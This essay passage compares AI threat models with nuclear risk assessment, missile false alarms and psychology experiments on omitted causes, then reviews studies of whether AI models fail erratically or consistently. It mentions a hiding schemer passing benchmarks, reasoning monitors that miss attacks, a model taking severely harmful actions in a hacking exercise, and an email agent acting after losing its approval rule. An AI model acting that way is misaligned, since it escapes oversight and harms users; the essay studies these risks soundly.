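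In January 1979, the NRC accepted the outside reviewers' findings on WASH-1400. On 28 March, at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to let out pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Another reading led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Core damage began about two hours into the accident, and much of the fuel melted.

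The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was in effect a small leak, and the operators' mistake made it much worse. WASH-1400 had emphasised both kinds of failure, and in 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open after a similar disturbance at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Since the general path was already known, the failure was mainly one of preventive effort, which is the third claim people make about AI threat models. WASH-1400's estimates could not have singled out this valve, because the study modelled two reactors of other designs. The accident later became the standard example for normal accident theory, which holds that some systems are too complex and tightly connected for anyone to prevent such combinations of failures.

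The last safeguard, the building around the reactor, kept most of the radioactive material in. As a result, the reactor released about two million times less radioactive iodine than Chernobyl did in 1986, according to figures from Siu, Stutzke and colleagues.

### The flood that risk assessors overlooked

On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm pushed waves over the dyke at the Blayais nuclear plant in France. Wind had already cut off some of the plant's outside power. Water got into two of the reactor units and knocked out pumps that would have cooled the reactor after a leak, and debris and flooding blocked the way to the site. The reactors survived undamaged. Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, report that the event apparently had a more than one in 1,000 chance of damaging a core, which the NRC would class as a significant near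 miss.

The French changed their design rules and flood protection afterwards. But Siu, Gifford and colleagues found that the incident had little effect on risk assessors in general until after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, a tsunami flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. According to *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), risk assessors had generally discounted external floods, and many treated natural hazards as an optional part of the analysis.

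Fukushima is good evidence that models underweight some failure paths, but because it began with one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded, it is poor evidence that those paths are mundane. The accident did also involve mundane faults. Trucks with mobile generators started to arrive about six hours after the plant lost power, but workers did not get the first connection supplying electricity until the following afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at the neighbouring reactor wrecked that connection. The Fukushima Daini plant, ten kilometres away, kept one of its outside power lines and avoided a meltdown.

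Siu, Compton and colleagues also warn that analysts who consider only waves taller than the sea wall will miss lower floods that enter through gaps mistakenly left unsealed. NRC inspections after Fukushima found such weaknesses. In January 2014, heavy rain overwhelmed the storm drains at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, and water ran into a reactor's auxiliary building through unsealed conduits. A wave over the wall is also a stylised path, and adding it to the model could draw attention away from missing seals.

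### Computed and observed accident rates

After Fukushima, critics compared the computed frequencies with the number of accidents divided by reactor-years. That rate depends on which reactors and accidents they count. The table's fourth row comes from *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), and the fifth from *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018). The other rows use counts that Siu, Stutzke and colleagues compiled.

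| What the estimate counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's, with Fukushima as three accidents | 3 | 1,900 | about 630 |
| All reactors ever connected to the grid, including early and experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | about 1,300 |
| A narrower list that keeps one early American reactor | 6 | 15,400 | about 2,600 |
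| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Power reactors only, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 14,766 | about 3,700 |
| American light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 |

Recently computed accident rates for 61 American reactors range from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 250,000. The average is about one in 20,000, which matches the WASH-1400 figure.

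With so few accidents, chance could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, so even the lowest rate in it is higher than WASH-1400's one in 20,000. If the WASH-1400 rate had applied to every reactor in their count, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.74, and the chance of four or more about 0.7%. But WASH-1400 was about American reactors, for which the expected number is 0.19 and the chance of at least one accident is about 17%, so an accident there is not very surprising. The worldwide counts also stop soon after Fukushima, which makes the rate look high. If four accidents is still the right count at 20,000 reactor-years, the rate falls to one in 5,000.

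Siu, Stutzke and colleagues object that a worldwide average treats all reactors as alike and ignores the repairs that followed each accident. The objection is fair, but a defender of the models could raise it after any accident, because the plant that failed always differs in some way from those still running. Wheatley and colleagues offer a better test by adding up near misses, each weighted by its estimated chance of becoming a core damage accident. They find that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which supports today's computed values for American plants, mostly below one in 10,000.

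WASH-1400 fares much worse against the same evidence. The NRC estimates one accident in about 430 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, some 46 times the rate that WASH-1400 calculated in the middle of that period. The estimate depends heavily on Three Mile Island, where the NRC treats core damage as having been certain, although the valve that stuck open might have closed. The estimate also uses risk models to weight near misses, so it is not an independent check on those models. Between 2000 and 2010, 30% of the notable American near misses involved something that the NRC's models did not capture.

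Proske (2019), in *Comparison of Frequencies and Probabilities of Failure in Engineering Sciences*, is more favourable, concluding that computed probabilities of failure for bridges, dams and reactors agree reasonably well with observed frequencies because the models' errors seem to cancel out. In partial support of this, experts' early guesses about how often initiating events happen turned out to be too high, which would offset some missing paths. But the cancellation is a matter of luck, because leaving out a path can only make the total too low. For example, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues call the match between WASH-1400 and today's average largely coincidental, since WASH-1400 gave no figures for earthquakes, fires or floods inside the plant, and reactors have changed a great deal since. An analyst could therefore get the total about right and still spend the safety budget in the wrong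 places.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that risk models underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Some of that gap may exist because models of core damage don't cover expensive events that leave the core intact. For example, a 2007 earthquake at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant cost at least $12 billion, mostly in lost electricity, but was rated zero on the international scale of nuclear safety.

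These models are also far more detailed than any AI threat model. Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six probabilities, whereas the model for Switzerland's Leibstadt plant has 21,730 basic events, including human errors and equipment out of service for maintenance. But Siu, Stutzke and colleagues note that analysts typically put no number on "unknown unknowns", so these models usually lack the term $u$ for unlisted paths too.

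AI developers could copy the diagrams more easily than the failure rates. Pumps at different plants are similar enough that failure rates from one plant apply to others, and the NRC has found that the rates in its models generally match experience. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI monitor misses an attack or an engineer leaves a test network open, and new models replace old ones within months. Wheatley and colleagues think that even in nuclear power, the method is mainly useful for comparing designs. A developer could similarly use it to check whether two safeguards depend on the same setting, without trusting its estimate of the total risk.

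### False alarms of a nuclear attack

Reactor accidents provide little evidence of how often a mundane fault can start a chain of events that could lead to the very largest harms. Two false alarms in the American missile warning system are more relevant. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data from an exercise tape had entered the live system by mistake. The same false attack appeared on screens at other command posts. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no launch.

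On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's screens showed no attack, and the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense. A cheap computer chip had failed. The network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault recurred three days later, while engineers were still looking for its cause.

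In the first case, the latent fault was that test data could reach the live system. The United States later built a separate site for testing its warning software. Anthropic's open test network had a similar fault, but the confusion was reversed, and Claude Mythos 5 mistook real systems for an exercise.

The reassuring interpretation is that the safeguards worked. The tape and the chip could corrupt the screens but not the satellites and radars, so officers could check the warnings against an independent source. A random error is also unlikely to resemble a real attack, as the nonsensical numbers in 1980 showed, whereas an enemy trying to fake one would have taken more care.

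The alarming reading is that ordinary faults twice got as far as bomber crews and command aircraft, in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt what they saw. In a crisis, they might have believed it sooner. The record can't settle which reading is right. If two independent alarms both stop short of war, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such an alarm leads to war is

$$1 - \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78$$

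and even 20 harmless alarms would only bring it down to about 14%. These limits are also too generous to the safeguards, because after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to compile the record. Reactor statistics do not have this problem, since people survive to count the meltdowns.

Either reading applies to AI only where the safeguards are similar. Monitors that read a model's reasoning, like those that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, are not an independent source of evidence. A check on network traffic would be closer to the radar stations, because the model could not have changed the traffic by arguing.

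The risk also depends on what happens if nobody acts. A missile stays in its silo until somebody decides to launch it, so a false alarm can start a war only if a person also makes a mistake. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so people or machines have to keep cooling it. OpenAI's 2019 training run was like the reactor, because it continued while the researchers slept. An AI agent that must wait for approval is more like the missile, as long as it keeps following that rule. Summer Yue's email agent had to wait for approval at first, but a summary later left out that instruction.

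## Experiments on how people judge causes they are not shown

Reactor risk models usually include no estimate for accidents that nobody has listed, so anyone who relies on a model has to allow for those accidents themselves. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) reports an experiment that tested how well people do this, using a fault tree for a car that will not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats the instructions and main results.

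### A car that will not start

The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw all seven branches, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch.

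Cars still fail in the ways a diagram leaves out, so people should count those failures under "all other problems". Suppose the removed branches held 40 cases in 100 and "all other problems" held 10. "All other problems" should now hold 50. If people move only half of the missing 40 there, it holds 30, and they wrongly assign the other 20 to the branches still shown.

The psychologists also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table shows the average percentage of failures that each group attributed to each branch.

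| Branch | Students, full tree (93) | Students, first short tree (29) | Students, second short tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first short tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 | 10.8 | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 | 24.8 | removed |
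| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 | 2.5 | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "all other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

The branches missing from the first short tree were worth 39 points, and the students moved about 6 of those points, or 16%, to "all other". On the second short tree, they moved 28%. Mechanics who saw the first tree moved 41%, about two and a half times as much as the students, so it seems a little harsh for Slovic and colleagues to describe them as "almost as insensitive as lay persons". But the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

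The results show that people's estimates depend on which causes they see. The experiment did not compare those estimates with garage records, so it can't establish which were closest to the truth. The "should have been" row only reports the full-tree groups' answers, and among those groups, mechanics blamed the battery far more often than students did.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a short tree judged a car less likely to fail to start. This finding matters more for threat models because it means an incomplete list can lower readers' estimate of the total risk as well as distort the share they assign to each cause.

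People judged a branch of the tree much the same whether they saw only its name or also its contents. If this carries over, a threat model needs little more than a line such as "staff misconfigure a safeguard" for readers to give that danger some weight. Splitting a branch in two, however, made the same problems seem to cause about 30% more failures. By the same reasoning, a writer who describes five varieties of scheming AI and one of human error will make scheming seem more likely, even without adding evidence.

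### Why "all other problems" stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and few come to mind for "all other problems". The second is ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. Someone might reasonably file a corroded cable under "battery" if the tree has no branch for the starting system. The third is credibility. Readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. To separate these explanations, they varied how believable the cover story was and recorded which causes people could think of on their own.

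If credibility is the main cause, a list of AI failure paths will mislead people more when its author is well known than when the author is anonymous, and a clear warning about what the list omits would help. If availability is the main cause, a warning will do little unless it includes examples. The warning in the 1978 instructions included no examples and was not enough.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same effect in managers and, as availability would predict, reduced it by having them think of more causes. But Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that asking for more causes can have the opposite effect. People who had to produce many reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to produce only a few. The first group apparently took the difficulty of thinking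 of many reasons as a sign that other problems were rare.

Expertise probably explains the conflict. In Ofir's later experiments, people who knew little about the subject based their judgments on how easily they could recall reasons, while those who knew more relied on the reasons themselves. Managers judging business failures would be among the more knowledgeable, so a longer list would raise their estimates. Ofir also found that knowledgeable people were less biased to begin with, though they still moved too little probability to "all other problems".

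AI researchers are hard to place in either group. They know a great deal about models, but someone who has spent years on reward functions may know little about database permissions. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) argues that experts are fairly good at spotting errors in a design, because they recognise the signs, but that omissions are hard to find. An engineer who judges a fault tree to be complete is probably comparing it with earlier trees for similar systems and remembering what those left out. There are no earlier AI catastrophes to show what the lists missed. Strigini acknowledges drawing mostly on psychologists who take a dim view of human judgement, but this argument doesn't depend on their experiments.

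### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares description $A$ with the alternative $B$, the judged probability of $A$ is

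$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support. Breaking a description into its parts, which the theory calls unpacking, usually increases its support, either because the parts remind people of cases they had forgotten or because naming a case makes it stand out.

Suppose someone is judging whether a future AI disaster will come from a scheming system or from "something else". If scheming has a support of 6 and "something else" has 2, the judged probability of scheming is 6 out of 8, or 75%. If changing "something else" to "a wrong setting, a broken monitor, a bad update, or something else" raises its support to 4, the judged probability of scheming falls to 6 out of 10, or 60%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

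*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. The researchers described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

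In another test, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. The excess vanished when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and a 21% chance of dying during it. So the doctors' estimates were too high because they neglected alternatives that nobody had spelled out, not because they exaggerated whatever the question asked about.

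This result also weakens the credibility explanation, because the researchers had told the Tel Aviv doctors that colleagues were judging other outcomes. A doctor who knows this has no reason to read the question as a hint that one outcome is especially likely.

Unpacking also changed what people would do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions. The symptoms were identical, and both versions said that many diagnoses were possible. Similarly, a company whose threat model omits a danger could skip a check that its staff would have thought worthwhile if somebody had mentioned the danger.

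In later experiments, unpacking a category into only its unlikely members sometimes made the whole category seem less likely. This is a problem for anyone who uses strange stories to argue that mundane faults deserve attention. The story of a candle setting fire to a reactor's cables is memorable, but a reader may conclude that only something equally odd could disable both safety systems.

Ambiguous evidence adds to the distortion by raising the judged probability of each explanation it fits, an effect Koehler, Brenner and Tversky studied in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. If a model switches off its own monitor, the cause might be scheming, a badly designed reward or an old script. Three specialists who each assess only one of these causes could all become more confident, and their probabilities could easily add up to more than 100%.

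### Why detailed stories seem likely

Probability theory puts a firm limit on detailed stories. Two things can't both happen more often than either one happens, so for any events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. "Bank teller and active feminist" sounded more like Linda than "bank teller" did, and most people ranked it as more probable, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

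The same thing happened with forecasts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and the average answer was 2.2%. Other students estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

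Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the averages don't show which group made the mistake. Probably both did. The group given the detailed story may have overrated it because it was coherent, and the group given the bare question may have underrated a suspension because they didn't think of Poland, one of its main causes, just as the students underrated "all other problems".

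People can overrate detailed stories and also underrate causes missing from a description, because in both cases the description influences them too much. A story adds conditions, which can't make an event more likely, but it also supplies a cause, which makes the event easier to imagine. A bare category like "accidents" includes far more possibilities but brings much less to mind.

Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose that a takeover story has four steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of about 41%. Now suppose that a system can also fail in any of 40 independent ways, each with a probability of 1.3%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

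$$1 - 0.987^{40} \approx 0.41$$

The risks are equal, but every step of the first looks probable, while nobody would write a scenario about any one of the 40. Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps, as Carlsmith did, at least helps protect against overestimating how likely the story is.

People also overrate some dramatic dangers, even when they are listed without detail. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), participants judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed roughly 11 times as many Americans. Two newspapers that Slovic and colleagues discuss carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The coverage may have shaped readers' beliefs, or journalists may simply have shared them. Either way, people may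 still underrate a mundane fault after it is added to a threat model.

Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities ("how many people out of 100?") reduces the conjunction fallacy, and *Support Theory* reports that it also reduces the excess when people judge several possibilities separately. The 1978 experiment also asked for frequencies (how many starting failures in 100 came from each branch), but people still neglected the branches they were not shown.

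### Imagining that a plan has failed

The premortem is a popular method for getting people to think of missing causes. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method, drawing on an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) reported in *Back to the Future*. They asked people to explain events, varying whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the outcome as certain. Moving the event into the past had little effect by itself.

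The experiment measured how many reasons people gave and what kind they were, not whether the reasons were correct. It therefore does not support the claim, often made by advocates of the premortem, that the method makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome. Concrete reasons are still useful to someone writing a threat model, because "the alert went to a person who had left the company" suggests a fix and "poor oversight" does not. But a premortem does not estimate how likely each cause is. Ofir's results suggest that people who know little about a system might struggle to fill a long list and then conclude that the danger is small. A vivid imagined failure could also seem more likely than it is, like the flood in California.

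### Applying the results to AI

Participants in these experiments judged cars, businesses, patients and diplomatic relations, so applying the results to AI threat models is an inference. The inference is fairly plausible, because the effect appeared in several professions and with quite different questions. However, most participants answered quickly about a list that somebody else had written. Carlsmith's account and *AI 2027* took their own writers months, and both had critics who were eager to point out what was missing.

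The experiments imply that people underrate whatever the list leaves out, whether or not it is mundane. Most programmers' lists of what can go wrong with software include plenty of wrong settings and no scheming AI, so those programmers would underrate scheming AI.

The 1978 percentages also can't serve as a correction factor for $u$, the term for unlisted paths. The psychologists removed branches that the students thought caused 39% or more of all failures. If the paths missing from an AI threat model make up only 2% of the real risk, a reader who ignores them completely is hardly misled.

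A simple experiment could test directly whether AI risk experts neglect causes they are not shown. Researchers could give one group of experts a full list of causes, including mundane faults such as wrong settings, failed monitors and careless permissions, and give another group the same list without those faults. A third group's list would keep the mundane faults but leave out scheming and malicious use. Each group would divide 100 hypothetical catastrophes among the causes on its list, with a line for "anything else". Comparing the groups would show whether experts neglect all missing causes equally or neglect mundane faults more.

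## Experiments on whether AI models fail erratically or consistently

The best-known AI takeover stories need a system that consistently pursues one wrong aim. If a plan like Agent-4's in *AI 2027* took ten steps, and the system had an independent 50% chance of working towards the wrong aim at each step, it would complete all ten about once in 1,000 tries. But an erratic system can destroy a database with a single bad command. If AI models mostly fail erratically, threat models should probably give more weight to accidents and less to long schemes.

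Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2023 blog post that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, an idea the post called the hot mess theory of intelligence. In the post's survey, five scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Six others ranked the same list by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey is more useful for suggesting the theory than for supporting it, because the judges disagreed widely about coherence and, as Sohl-Dickstein pointed out, a clever plan can look like no plan to people who don't understand it.

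### Separating erratic errors from consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models directly. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

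$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Programming tasks give the simplest example. An attempt scores 1 for each automated test that the model's code passes and 0 for each that it fails. If the model passes a given test with probability $p$, its error on that test is

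$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Suppose that two models each attempt a task with ten tests 30 times. The first always passes the same eight tests and fails the same two. Its error is 0.2, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes every test in 24 of the 30 attempts. Its error is also 0.2, but the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 80%. In this example, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed, so retrying would help only the second model.

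Mundane failures can also be consistent. In 2019, a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed a sign and produced a model that wrote explicit text whatever the passage, so nearly all of its error would count as bias. Ordinary software bugs also tend to recur under the same conditions, which is why engineers can reproduce them. Consistent error is therefore compatible with either a scheming system or a wrong setting.

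Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They measured error on multiple-choice questions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a squared-error version gave the same pattern.

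The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they sampled three answers with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. Thirty answers per question were enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark, but sampling a single question more times can reveal rarer answers. A harmful error that happens once in 1,000 attempts has about a 3% chance of appearing in 30.

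### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that every model's error-incoherence was higher on questions it reasoned about for longer. In the software repairs, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took.

Question difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning, since models reason longer about harder questions. One participant in the online discussion of the paper called the result trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and that there is no reason for wrong aims to become more common at the same rate. To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. The group with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

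That is a partial answer because it rules out only the simplest explanation, that the long attempts were just the ones on hard questions. Some questions may have one or two answers that a short argument can support and several more that need a long one. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. A split at the median can't distinguish this from a model becoming more erratic as it reasons longer.

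The result also does not mean that developers should make models think less. When Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect a larger allowance gives models more room to notice and correct mistakes.

The results for model size are much more mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance on these questions, but variance fell more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for the Gemma3 models, but not for the Llama3 models. The paper's abstract mentions that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", which is true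 but omits how many settings showed the opposite. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this complaint, noting that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

In one experiment, the share of error due to variance did rise clearly with model size. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. An objection in the forum post is that the smallest networks had high bias because they lacked the ability to follow the path, not because they had learned a different objective. This objection seems right. A network that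 stalls halfway makes a consistent error without having a different objective, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable system would acquire one.

### What a share of error can and cannot show

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also criticizes the incoherence measure itself. In its example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost perfectly "incoherent" because variance makes up over 99.9% of its error, yet the model hardly ever does anything wrong. The post questions why this score should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests.

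One of the paper's researchers replied in the discussion that this would still be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would be unlikely to stay the same over time or across copies of the model. That is a fair point, since long schemes need that kind of consistency. But it only addresses the kind of errors that remain, and someone deciding whether to deploy a model also needs to know how many there are.

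A model's failure rate and its error-incoherence can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If the correct behaviour is to take no such action, the formula for $p$ gives Mythos 5 an error-incoherence of 20% and the newer models 70%. Mythos 5 failed fairly consistently in this exercise, which began with a mundane fault.

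Benchmarks may also miss deceptive schemers, the systems that worry people most. The post argues that the paper basically assumes them away. The researcher answered that a schemer easily fits the framework as a system with high bias, since it reliably brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct by definition, but a schemer that is still hiding would answer science questions as well as it could, leaving only its honest mistakes to measure. A benchmark could therefore rate it as erratic, without revealing its goal, until it acted.

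Variance also lumps together failures that need different fixes. An agent may lose an instruction it received early in a long task, as Summer Yue's email agent did. It may never look for a fact that one query would have supplied, or it may have all the facts but resolve a conflict between two rules badly. Restoring the instruction just before the agent acts would fix only the first failure. Whether a failure counts as erratic also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Yue's agent looks unpredictable if the size of the inbox varies, but it might well have failed every time on the large inbox.

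Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, but worry that it could become the main source of error as more capable models reduce the others. Anthropic's flawed training tasks are an example of this second kind, because a badly written task can teach a model to cheat consistently.

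The criticism had some effect. One of the researchers accepted in a reply that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Another reply contained an apology for a hastily written blog post about the paper, but defended the paper itself. The blog post originally called the results "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and the revised version calls them "a piece of evidence". Much of the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the first version had "incoherence". Its abstract still predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

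The models are also out of date. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini were among the leading models when the researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, but their developers have since replaced them several times.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A newer test covers current models, though only on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. Typical tasks are counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a family only if at least three of four people could solve its first question. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday requests.

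They ran 18 models on every question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

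The drop looks like evidence of erratic behaviour, but much of it isn't. If the errors had fallen at random across all answers, these five models would have got 16 in a row right only about 60% of the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(0.978^{16} + 0.973^{16} + 0.968^{16} + 0.968^{16} + 0.956^{16}\right) \approx 0.60$$

They did far better than that because their errors clustered on a few questions that they nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed in all six runs and half to questions that it sometimes got right. The published averages show that after one wrong answer, the chance that three more attempts would also fail was between 52% and 71% for 17 of the models and about 95% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable model in the test, and its errors were the most consistent. This agrees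 with Hägele and colleagues' finding for larger models on easy questions, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

Failures were often idiosyncratic, in that a model that failed one variant of a question usually answered the other three correctly every time. But different companies' models tended to fail the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three variants together accounted for 11. A developer who had tested only those three would have had little warning of the problem.

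Whether errors are random or consistent matters for safeguards that use one AI model to check another. If a monitor misses 10% of attacks at random, three readings of the same transcript will all miss an attack only one time in 1,000. If it always misses the same kind of attack, three readings will still miss 10%. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Using another company's model as the second reader should help more, but a shared blind spot like the one in the spatial family would make both readers miss the same attack, which is a common-cause failure. Of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, 73% were mistakes in reading images, so the overlap may be smaller for monitors that read text.

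Hägele and colleagues point out another limit of repetition, which is that an agent usually can't undo an action and average several attempts. For example, asking a model 32 times whether to delete a folder only helps if the company asks before the model deletes it.

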